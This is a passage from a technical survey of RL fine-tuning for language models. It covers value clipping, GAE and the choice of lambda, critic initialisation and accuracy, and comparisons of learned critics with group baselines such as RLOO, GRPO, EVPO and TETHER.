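$$L_V^{\text{clip}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V-V^{\text{targ}})^2,\ (V^{\text{clip}}-V^{\text{targ}})^2\big)\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from when the batch was collected. Suppose that the old prediction is 0.4, the target is 1 and $\epsilon_v=0.2$. The loss pulls the prediction up as far as 0.6. Beyond that, the maximum selects the clipped term, which no longer depends on the current prediction, so the gradient is zero. If an update for other text pushes the prediction down to 0.1, the ordinary squared error is the larger of the two and the gradient stays on.

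The formula resembles policy clipping, but the policy's clip range applies to a ratio of probabilities, while the value clip range is in units of reward. A range of 0.2 is a fifth of the scale if rewards are 0 or 1, but a fortieth if a reward model's scores run from −4 to 4 and the code does not normalise them. In the second case, a badly wrong prediction may take many batches to correct.

There is little evidence that value clipping helps RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues turned off both value and policy clipping in runs with a learned reward model and saw no meaningful change in learning. Zheng and colleagues kept value clipping in their final recipe, but found that adjustments to the advantages could conflict with adjustments to the value loss, and they advise against combining the two.

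### From one-step errors to GAE

Once the critic has produced its values, the code has to turn them into advantages. Let $s_t$ be the text before token $t$, take a discount factor of 1, and set the value after the final token to 0. The one-step prediction error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

$\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction after token $t$ is added, plus any reward for that token. If the critic were exact, $\delta_t$ would equal the token's advantage, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next text.

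Real critics are not exact, so it makes sense to look further ahead. Adding up $k$ successive errors cancels all the values in between:

$$A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l}=r_t+\dots+r_{t+k-1}+V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

The $k$-step estimate uses $k$ actual rewards and then uses the critic to estimate the rest, which is called bootstrapping. Increasing $k$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic but adds more randomness from the tokens the policy samples.

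Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) avoids choosing one $k$ by averaging over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$A_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}A_t^{(k)}.$$

The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k>l$. Its total weight is therefore $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\dots)=\lambda^l$, which gives the form that code uses:

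$$A_t^{\lambda}=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad\text{or}\qquad A_t^{\lambda}=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1}^{\lambda}.$$

The second version needs only one pass, backwards from the last token. For example, suppose a three-token response has a final reward of 1, no KL penalty, and critic values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 before its first, second and third tokens.

| Token | Value before it | Reward | $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ |
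|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.561 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is the return minus the critic's value, and the first token gets the most credit because the critic's prediction before it was furthest below the final reward. At $\lambda=0$ each token gets credit only for the change in prediction it caused, which reverses the order, so the last token gets the most.

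The same calculation gives the critic's training targets, $V_t^{\text{targ}}=A_t^\lambda+V(s_t)$. At $\lambda=1$ the target is 1 at all three positions. At $\lambda=0.95$ the targets are 0.961, 0.985 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ they are 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and the first two are the critic's predictions for the next position.

Lower $\lambda$ reduces the variance of the advantage estimate. With an exact critic, TD errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, so this variance is $\sum_l\lambda^{2l}\operatorname{Var}(\delta_{t+l})$. If every error had the same variance, the total at $\lambda=0.95$ would be at most about ten times that variance, however long the response. At $\lambda=1$, the total for the first token of a thousand-token response would be a thousand times that variance. The errors of a real critic are correlated, so the general formula, given by Yuan and colleagues, also has covariance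 terms.

The code should compute a response's advantages before the critic trains on that response, so that the baseline stays independent of the response being evaluated. Venkatraman and colleagues do this by adding each response to the critic's training data only after computing its advantages.

### The bias when λ is below 1

The reduction in variance has a cost if the critic is wrong. Let $e(s)$ be the critic's error at a partial response, meaning its prediction minus the true value. Substituting into the GAE sum shows that these errors change the advantage by

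$$-e(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e(s_{t+l}).$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, so, like any other error in a baseline, it adds noise but does not change the expected gradient. The sum depends on the token and the text after it. It raises the advantage of tokens that lead to text the critic overrates, which biases the policy towards that text. At $\lambda=1$ the sum vanishes, so even a very bad critic adds noise but no bias.

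Long responses make the problem worse. When $n$ tokens follow a token, the final reward has weight $\lambda^n$ in that token's advantage, and the critic's later predictions have the remaining $1-\lambda^n$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight of final reward, 50 tokens later | 100 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later | 8,192 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.003% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.6% | About 0 | About 0 |
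| 0.99 | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.004% | About 0 |
| 0.999888 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 89.4% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tiny weight does no harm if the critic is accurate, because its later predictions then carry the same information with less noise. But code with a single $\lambda$ setting also uses it for the critic's targets. At 0.95 the weights on successive errors add up to 20, so each round of training passes information about the final reward back by roughly 20 tokens. In a response of several thousand tokens, real rewards can have almost no effect on the critic's early predictions for a long time. Yuan and colleagues add that fitting the critic to targets built partly from its own output tends to be unstable, whereas at $\lambda=1$ the critic fits observed returns.

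### Early tests with reward models

The value $\lambda = 0.95$ comes from robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. In RLHF, most of the return is a single score at the end. Zheng and colleagues compared values of $\lambda$ in a supplementary test and found that 0 gave lower variance but was numerically less stable, while 1 gave higher variance. They used 0.9 in all their other experiments, following earlier PPO code.

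In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, using a learned reward model and $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell, so $\lambda = 1$, which has no bias and the most variance, did best. They argue that this is because a fine-tuned language model is a very different starting point from the random policies used in robot control. After the first token, their model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16. With so few plausible choices, the gradient is not very noisy to begin with, so accepting bias to reduce the variance gains little.

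The comparison between standard PPO and a version with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, both of which have a critic, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the $\lambda=1$ model's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 52.3% of the time, against 32.0% for PPO. Clipping made little difference in separate tests, so $\lambda$ is the more likely cause of the gap. PPO's responses were also much shorter, averaging 16.5 tokens against 39.1.

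The sweep gave good evidence against 0.95 but weaker evidence for exactly 1, because it measured the proxy reward and included no setting between the two. Ahmadian and colleagues grouped 0.95 with 1 as a low-bias choice. That is fair for very short responses, but for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 is in practice much closer to 0.

### Repairs for long responses

This weakness caused training to fail in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. Yuan and colleagues applied standard PPO to competition mathematics, with rewards from a rule-based checker. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy dropped. The checker was unlikely to favour short answers, so they examined the advantages and found that these were more positively biased for earlier tokens.

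Initialising the critic from a reward model can bias its advantage estimates. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its end, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the shorter it is. A critic that starts with these weights therefore predicts too low a value early in a response and higher values as the response goes on. Each step then looks like an improvement, and these spurious gains accumulate in the advantages of early tokens.

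The GAE formula suggests one way this shortens responses. Suppose that stopping now and continuing both have a true expected reward of 0.5, but the critic values unfinished text at 0.2. At $\lambda=0$, the end-of-sequence token has an average advantage of 0.3 because it collects the real reward, while a token that continues has an advantage of 0, so the policy learns to stop. At $\lambda=1$, both choices have the same average advantage.

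As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which makes two changes. First, it pre-trains the critic for longer. A fixed policy, such as the fine-tuned model, generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their full returns until its loss and its explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that it predicts) settle. This critic can then initialise many runs. Second, VC-PPO uses a $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The critic therefore learns from the full reward at every position, while the advantages keep the lower variance that a smaller $\lambda$ gives.

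On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), these changes raised the score from 5.6 to 49.0, and tests that removed each one showed that both were necessary. Yuan and colleagues also state that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This claim is too strong, because their derivation removes only the prediction at the current token and leaves the later ones. At $\lambda=0.95$, an inaccurate critic therefore still biases the policy, however it was trained.

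The same ByteDance team's next method, *VAPO* (2025), keeps both changes and replaces the fixed policy setting with one that depends on the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The sum of the weights on successive errors is then about $\alpha l$, so GAE's look-ahead window grows in proportion to the response length. For long responses, the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage is roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. This weight is 37% with $\alpha=1$ and 0.005% with $\alpha=0.1$, so the balance between critic and reward still depends on the choice of $\alpha$.

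With a checker and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO, and none of its runs crashed. VAPO also changed the clipping range, the way the loss averages over tokens and the number of responses per prompt, and added a loss term that trains the model to imitate correct answers. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how much the length-dependent $\lambda$ contributed.

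Venkatraman and colleagues tested the effect of $\lambda$ alone in 2026. They wanted the first token of an 8,192-token response to keep 40% of the final reward's weight, which requires $\lambda=0.4^{1/8192}\approx0.999888$. On a mixture of automatically checked reasoning tasks, a four-billion-parameter model earned clearly more reward with this setting than with $\lambda=1$, both with an ordinary critic and with one that had access to the reference answer. They ran only two seeds of each. Still, the result explains how earlier studies could have concluded that 1 is best. Those studies compared it with values such as 0.95, which at these lengths remove almost all of the reward's weight from early tokens, and skipped the narrow range where a little bootstrapping helps.

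All three papers use full returns as the critic's targets, but they differ on the policy's $\lambda$. The best value probably depends on response length and the critic's accuracy. All three used checkers rather than learned reward models. A finer sweep with a learned reward model is needed to test whether a $\lambda$ just below 1 would also help in RLHF, where responses are often shorter.

Zheng and colleagues' finding that the critic's starting weights hardly matter now looks specific to dialogue, where responses are far shorter than in competition mathematics and a critic's initial errors have less chance to build up. Their advice to pre-train the critic has held up better.

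### Published settings

| Source | Reward | Value coefficient | $\lambda$ | Value clip range | Critic learning rate | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, defaults | Reward model | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reward model | Not listed | 0.9 | Clipped, range not listed | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, main runs | Checker | Not listed | 1 | Not listed | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

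Where the critic and policy have different learning rates, the critic's is about three times the policy's in one case and ten times in the other. This makes sense because the critic has to keep up with a changing policy. Venkatraman and colleagues also trained the critic on each response up to twice, drawing from a store of 256 recent ones, because slightly outdated data harms value learning less than it harms policy updates. They updated the critic only 20 times before they began training the policy, and expect that much longer pre-training on responses from a range of policies would improve it.

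Hugging Face's defaults suit short text. The default response length is 53 tokens, so the final reward still has a weight of about 7% in the first token's advantage. With the same $\lambda$ and responses of several thousand tokens, the advantages of early tokens would depend almost entirely on the critic. In the library's own test on Reddit summaries, GPT-4o mini preferred the output of a one-billion-parameter model 64.7% of the time after PPO training, compared with 33.0% before reinforcement learning.

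### How accurate a critic can get

All these repairs assume that a critic with enough good data will become accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested this assumption separately from the rest of reinforcement learning. They froze an eight-billion-parameter policy and trained critics to predict its success on mathematics problems scored by a checker. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it several times and averaging the rewards. The critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

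The error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. Shan and colleagues had already adopted VC-PPO's pre-training and full-return targets and found them insufficient.

Their explanation draws on complexity theory. A standard critic computes its value estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Such computations fall in TC⁰, a class that researchers widely believe to be smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Some value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P, so if that belief is correct, no critic of this kind can represent them, however wide its layers. This establishes that hard cases exist, but not that school and competition mathematics is among them. The flat results across sizes could also have other causes, such as noisy targets.

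The proposed remedy is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It receives the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent average reward, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the code converts to a value between 0 and 1. The critic needs information about the policy because a value predicts how well that particular policy will do, and a weak model may fail after a step that a strong model would recover from. GPT-5 was a poor critic without this information, although it is much stronger than the policy it was judging.

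The reasoning critic was more accurate than a standard critic, improved with size, and led to better policies in the long run. It has to generate text for every value it estimates, so it scores segments of a response rather than single tokens. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues go further for tasks where a checker can verify the response, treating the entire response as one action while keeping a separate value function.

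Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, consider it redundant in RLHF to train a reward model first and then learn a critic from its scores during reinforcement learning, because no new information about people's preferences arrives once they have finished comparing responses. They pre-train a value model directly instead. However, a value depends on the policy as well as on people's preferences. As the policy improves, partial responses that used to end badly start to end well, and a value model that does not keep learning will continue to assign them values that are too low.

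## Choosing between a learned critic and group averages

A critic needs its own network, training and a well-chosen λ, and its value estimates can still be wrong. Group baselines, such as those in RLOO and GRPO, avoid these problems because there is no critic to train or to lag behind the policy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) recounts that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance with GRPO.

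Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic the size of the policy roughly doubles memory use and optimisation compute. A group baseline avoids this increase, but it needs several responses to every prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. A critic can give each token its own credit and work with one response per prompt, but only if its predictions are good enough.

### What the RLHF win rates compare

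The best-known case against PPO in RLHF comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, who used learned reward models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. They report that "vanilla policy gradient" beat PPO's win rate by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although the smallest gap in the final results is 2.8 points. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a reference response.

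| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with GAE | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, λ = 1 | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | The other response | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other three | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

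Both methods in the 20.3-point comparison have a critic and differ mainly in λ, so the headline figure says little about critics as such.

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of removing the critic. Replacing it with a running average of rewards raised the win rate by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Each win rate is based on 1,000 test prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these gains are too small to show that dropping the critic improves quality. However, they suggest that the critic brought no benefit to justify the extra memory and computation it requires.

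RLOO's lead is larger. With two responses per prompt, it beat REINFORCE by 3.5 to 9.7 points, although some of this gain may come from training on more text rather than from the better baseline. But increasing the number of responses from two to four lowered the win rate on Pythia dialogue by 3.9 points.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results partly to starting from a fine-tuned model, which already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so the gradient estimates have little noise to reduce. They add that the reward model scores only whole responses, and that adding a token to a text has a fully predictable result. A response can therefore be treated as a single action, and there is no need to estimate values for partial responses.

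The first part of this argument is a reason to avoid a low λ, but not a critic with λ = 1, which adds no bias. Whole responses can also vary a lot even when probability is concentrated on one token at each position. If the most likely token had a probability of 60% at every position, the chance that a 40-token response used the most likely token every time would be about one in 750 million. The gradient, however, depends on how much the rewards of those responses differ.

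The responses in these experiments were also very short. On Llama dialogue, no method in the table averaged more than about 61 tokens per response. A value estimate can change little over so few tokens, and a single score for the whole response loses little detail. The comparison could have a different result for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens, or for agents, which act over many turns.

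The choice also depends on batch size. A larger batch averages out the noise that a critic is meant to reduce, but it doesn't reduce the bias from bootstrapping. Consistent with this, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that PPO generally leads at small batch sizes. At larger ones, GRPO often overtakes PPO with heavy bootstrapping and matches PPO with light bootstrapping. GRPO needs larger batches to catch up on longer, more complex tasks.

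### Explained variance and the zero boundary

A critic reduces noise if its errors are smaller than the real differences in value between partial responses. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this condition into a test that uses only numbers PPO code already computes.

Take a task with one reward at the end of the response and set λ = 1. Let $G$ be the return, $V^\pi(s)$ the true value of a partial response $s$, and $V(s)$ the critic's prediction. Then

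$$G=V^\pi(s)+\varepsilon,\qquad V(s)=V^\pi(s)+e(s),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the luck of the tokens still to come and $e$ is the critic's error. Write $S$ for the variance of the true values, $N$ for the variance of the luck and $E$ for the variance of the critic's error. If the baseline is a constant, the advantage has variance $S+N$. If the baseline is the critic's prediction, the true value cancels and the advantage is $\varepsilon-e$, with variance $E+N$ as long as luck and error are uncorrelated. Explained variance compares the two:

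$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}=1-\frac{E+N}{S+N}=\frac{S-E}{S+N}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether $S$ exceeds $E$. The critic leaves less noise in the advantages than a constant does when the sign is positive, and more when it is negative.

For example, suppose half the partial responses have a true value of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and the reward is 0 or 1. Then $S=0.09$, $N=0.16$, and a constant baseline leaves a variance of 0.25.

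| Standard deviation of critic's error | Variance of advantages | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.28 |

Even a perfect critic reaches only 0.36 here, because it cannot predict the random part of the outcome. A low positive figure can therefore be close to the best possible on one task and far from it on another.

The assumptions hold in a typical RLVR run with λ = 1, but an implementation can easily break them. If the critic trains on a batch before the code measures explained variance on it, the critic has already been fitted to the noise in those returns, and the measured value is too high. If λ is below 1, the advantages also include the critic's later predictions, and explained variance doesn't measure the bias they introduce. Explained variance also ignores constant offsets. A critic that adds 0.5 to every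 otherwise accurate prediction scores the same as one without the offset, though it may be a worse baseline than the mean reward. Normalising the advantages to a mean of zero over the batch removes the offset.

Explained variance over a whole batch can overstate a critic's advantage over group averages, because it compares the critic with one constant for all prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with 10%. A critic that recognises the prompt but learns nothing from the response has an explained variance of 0.64 over the batch. Within any one prompt its predictions are constant and its explained variance is zero, so it does no better than a good group average. Comparing a critic with GRPO therefore requires measuring explained variance among responses to the same prompt. Pan and colleagues' switching rule does this, but their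 published curve for one task pools all 128 responses in a batch.

At the first token, the critic's only input is the prompt, which is the same for every response in a group, so its explained variance within the group is always zero. The critic can do better than the group average only at later positions.

### Switching between baselines

Pan and colleagues first checked that an inaccurate critic causes poor training. They trained a policy with PPO on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, for 200 steps, then for another 150 steps with random noise added to every critic output. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while a typical value was about 0.5. Success fell steadily as the noise grew, and training collapsed at a standard deviation of 10.

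This shows the cause but not where the boundary lies. With rewards of 0 or 1, noise of 1 already lowers explained variance to −3 or below.

On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps of ordinary PPO. During that period, gradients were unusually large and success was low. Two changes helped on both Sokoban and FrozenLake. One replaced the critic with the batch mean for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake. The other trained the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy.

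EVPO trains a critic throughout and automatically chooses a baseline for each group of responses. It uses the critic if the critic's explained variance is positive for that group, and the group mean otherwise. All tasks in the main comparison had automatically checked rewards. The mathematics runs used a seven-billion-parameter model, and the other runs used a three-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
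|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 13.3% | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product) | 2.5% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 33.2% | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks. GRPO's 0.6-point lead on mathematics is too small to be meaningful, because it amounts to three answers out of 512, and the 512 answers came from only 32 problems.

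The set-up also favoured PPO. Pan and colleagues chose each task's learning rate by PPO's results on a single seed and used it for the other methods. On Sokoban, PPO and EVPO trained for 500 steps, but GRPO trained for only 400. Each figure is the best point on a method's validation curve, which inflates the scores of methods with noisy curves. These choices probably don't explain all of the wide gaps on the games, but the gaps are a poor guide to how far a well-tuned GRPO would fall behind.

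Pan and colleagues tested switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and success was highest at zero, which supports that choice more directly. With a positive threshold, training went well at first but collapsed later, when the policy needed more detailed credit assignment than a group mean could give. Negative thresholds slowed early training because the critic was still poorly trained.

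As training went on, EVPO chose the critic more often on Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics. On FrozenLake this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped improving. A reading that favours the critic early in a run may therefore not hold later.

EVPO still needs memory for a critic, even when it uses the group average instead. With 16 responses and rewards of 0 or 1, explained variance is noisy, so EVPO will sometimes pick the wrong baseline. It also uses a group's own rewards to choose that group's baseline, so the baseline depends on the response, which slightly biases the gradient.

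### Mixing the two

Switching between the critic and the group mean wastes information because it ignores one of the two estimates each time. Suppose the critic's error has a variance of 0.04 and the group mean's error has a variance of 0.09. Switching would mean using the critic alone, because its variance is lower. If the errors are uncorrelated, a weighted average with 69% of the weight on the critic and 31% on the group mean would reduce the error variance from 0.04 to 0.028.

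Pan and colleagues knew that mixing the learned critic with the group average was better in theory, but they switched between the two because the ideal weight depends on the true values, which nobody can observe. However, observed returns are enough to estimate that weight. The noise in a return adds the same expected squared error whatever the weight, so the mixture that best predicts returns is also closest to the true values.

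Venkatraman and colleagues use this idea in TETHER. Its baseline is

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}}+\rho\,V(s_t),$$

where $b^{\text{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out mean from RLOO. After each batch, the code finds the $\rho$ that minimises the squared difference between the baseline and the returns:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum (R-b^{\text{LOO}})(V-b^{\text{LOO}})}{\sum (V-b^{\text{LOO}})^2}.$$

The weight $\rho$ is high if the critic's departures from the group mean tend to match the observed outcomes, and near zero if they are unrelated to them. Training starts at $\rho=0$, and a running average keeps the weight from changing abruptly. The code applies each batch's estimate only to later batches, so no response affects its own baseline and the gradient stays unbiased.

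The same paper tests privileged critics, which are given a reference answer or other responses from the group. The results below compare the average training reward when using these critics with the average when using the group mean. All the tasks had checkers, and the policy had four billion parameters.

| Task | Responses per prompt | Ordinary critic | TETHER | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
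| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | 8 | Better | Better | Better |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | 4 | Slightly worse | About equal | Better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Worse | Worse, by less | Better |

TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all three tasks, and it beat both the critic and the group mean on a fourth, formal proofs in the Lean language. It is a fairly safe way to add a critic to a GRPO run that already works, though it can still lose, as it did on Sudoku.

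The final weight on the critic was also highest on Sudoku, although the critic alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic early in training slowed the policy's progress, and that this setback grew as training continued. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that replacing the critic for the first few dozen steps helped. Pre-training the critic for longer might have removed much of the problem.

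The results come from two or three seeds per method. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of sampled responses across methods but not total computation, and the critic runs used extra hardware. A fair comparison would give the group-mean runs equal resources, which could be used for more prompts, for example.

Sampling more responses per prompt would make the group mean only slightly more precise. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, going from eight responses to sixteen reduces the standard error of the leave-one-out mean from 0.19 to 0.13.

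### Better information or more computation for the critic

Privileged critics work because some value predictions, such as those for a half-filled Sudoku grid, are hard only for lack of information. The privileged critic had higher explained variance than the ordinary one in every test. Both this difference and the gain in reward were largest on Sudoku.

The CodeIO result matters most for tasks without reference answers. On CodeIO, the critic saw only the other three responses and their rewards, which any group method already has. With this information, the critic went from slightly worse than the group mean to better than it. In RLHF there is rarely one correct reply to show the critic, but other replies and their scores are available.

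Shan and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that one-pass critics do not become more accurate as they get larger. Their alternative critic reasons in writing before it gives a score. They first train it to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then use reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the reward the policy's response later received and $\hat v$ is the critic's prediction.

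One test measured how often each critic, given several possible next segments of a solution, picked the one with the highest true value. Token-level credit depends on this ability.

| Number of segments | Random choice | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even with full pre-training, the one-pass critic picked the better of two segments only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some pairs may have had almost equal true values, so 100% accuracy is unrealistic. Still, the low accuracy helps explain why token-level credit often improves training less in practice than in theory. An ordinary critic can be quite good at telling easy problems from hard ones but poor at telling whether the next step is good or bad.

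The reasoning critic also generalised better to unfamiliar problems. Its squared error was 20% lower than the one-pass critic's on problems like those in training, and 52% lower on AIME 2024. This matters because the policy's responses drift away from the critic's early training data during a run.

The gains in the final policy were smaller. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 50.2% with GRPO, 49.9% with RLOO, 50.4% with VC-PPO (a pre-trained one-pass critic) and 51.9% with the reasoning critic. VC-PPO learned faster than the group methods at first, then lost nearly all of its lead. The reasoning critic kept improving, but most of its advantage came from two benchmarks, and it was a point behind GRPO on AIME 2025. Each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning offsets this, but the 1.7-point lead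 over GRPO doesn't show how well GRPO would do with the same computation.

### Values without a full critic

Another way to get the value of a partial response is to finish it several times and average the rewards. *VinePPO* (2024) does this during PPO training. This is easy with text, because the code only has to feed the partial response back to the model. It is impractical in many other reinforcement learning problems, where an earlier state can't be restored exactly. A robot, for example, can't be put back in the exact position it was in a moment ago.

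Value estimates made by sampling continuations from each step are unbiased under the current policy and need no training, so they cannot be out of date. However, they require a lot of extra generation. Sampling eight continuations from the start of each step in a ten-step response takes 80 continuations, or roughly as much text as 40 extra responses. Even then, the estimate for a step with a true value of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.18. The method is most attractive when generation takes little compute compared with updating the model, or for checking a critic's accuracy on a small sample.

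Choi and colleagues instead look for a baseline estimate that needs less compute. Their method, POISE, uses only a linear regression to predict the baseline from the policy's internal activations and the entropy of its output. The policy already computes these inputs, so the extra compute is negligible. POISE keeps training the regression on recent batches.

In tests on mathematics, coding and other checkable tasks, this regression was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the policy. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the critic saw only the prompt, while the regression could also use a finished response. When trained on six kinds of checkable task, POISE outperformed DAPO with the same amount of compute. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that resamples when all the rewards in a group are equal. POISE removes the need for large groups, but it gives each response a single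 baseline, so it doesn't provide token-level credit.

Xu and Ding need only one response per prompt because they use a running tally of each prompt's success rate as the baseline. In their GRPO runs on mathematics with a checker, the share of samples wasted because every response in the group received the same reward rose from about 60% to over 80%. Resampling until a group contains both a success and a failure takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ responses on average for a prompt with success rate $p$, which is about ten when $p$ is 10%. The tally makes this resampling unnecessary, and it cut the variance of the advantages by nearly half compared with using no baseline.

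Training with the tally gave about the same average accuracy as GRPO on five competition benchmarks when the model made a single attempt at each problem (56.0% compared with 55.7%). The tally's policy scored higher when the model answered each problem 32 times and took the most common answer (63.8% compared with 60.4%). Part of this gain may have come from choosing uncertain prompts more often, which the tally method also did. The method needed eight responses per prompt to set up the tally.

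Working with single responses also avoids waiting for the slowest response in a group, which can take a long time for agents that use tools. Xu and Ding's simulation achieves a speedup of 4.35 times by starting 48 responses and training on the first 24 to finish. If a real run discarded the other 24, it would train mostly on quick attempts and could teach the policy to avoid long ones. Keeping the slow responses for a later batch avoids that bias but means training on slightly outdated data.

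### A decision guide

Since the evidence varies so much with the setting, the table gives starting points and signs that another method might do better.

| Setting | Starting point | Reason to change |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies, reward model, two or more responses per prompt | RLOO | Generation is too slow for several responses |
| Short replies, reward model, one response per prompt | REINFORCE with a running average | Average scores differ widely between prompts, which favours a critic with λ = 1 |
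| Long reasoning, checker, large batches | Group mean | Most groups have equal rewards, or longer training brings no gain |
| Long or multi-turn tasks, small batches | Pre-trained critic mixed with the group mean, as in TETHER | Explained variance within groups stays at or below zero |
| One response per prompt, prompts that recur often | Running tally for each prompt | Most prompts appear only once or twice |
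| Reference answers available | Privileged critic | Its explained variance is no higher than an ordinary critic's |

The choice depends first on response length. In a 50-token reply there is little credit to divide among tokens, and the RLHF results give no reason to train a critic. A critic could help much more over thousands of tokens or many turns, but early predictions also become harder. The case for a critic weakens as batch size grows.

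A group baseline wastes samples when all the rewards in a group are equal, as Xu and Ding describe. This is common with a checker but rare with a reward model's graded scores, so the problem mostly affects RLVR. A group baseline is more efficient in RLHF than its record in RLVR suggests. All the evidence for the repairs to the critic comes from checkers, and it is uncertain how much of their benefit would carry over to a reward model that is often wrong.

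Explained variance is easy to log in any run that already has a critic. It should be computed from predictions made before the critic trains on the batch, compare responses to the same prompt, and be reported separately for early and late token positions. Averaging over many groups makes the figure much steadier. If it is negative in the first steps, the run needs more critic pre-training or a temporary group baseline. If it is still at or below zero after that, the critic is adding noise, and the group mean will do better for less money.

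## What an entropy term does to the policy

Adding an entropy term changes the objective, so even perfect training would lead to a different policy. This differs from adding a baseline, which reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

### Why entropy falls without a bonus

If the objective is expected reward alone, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. Its entropy is zero unless several responses tie. Learning therefore involves some loss of entropy, and how fast entropy falls depends on which tokens the updates favour.

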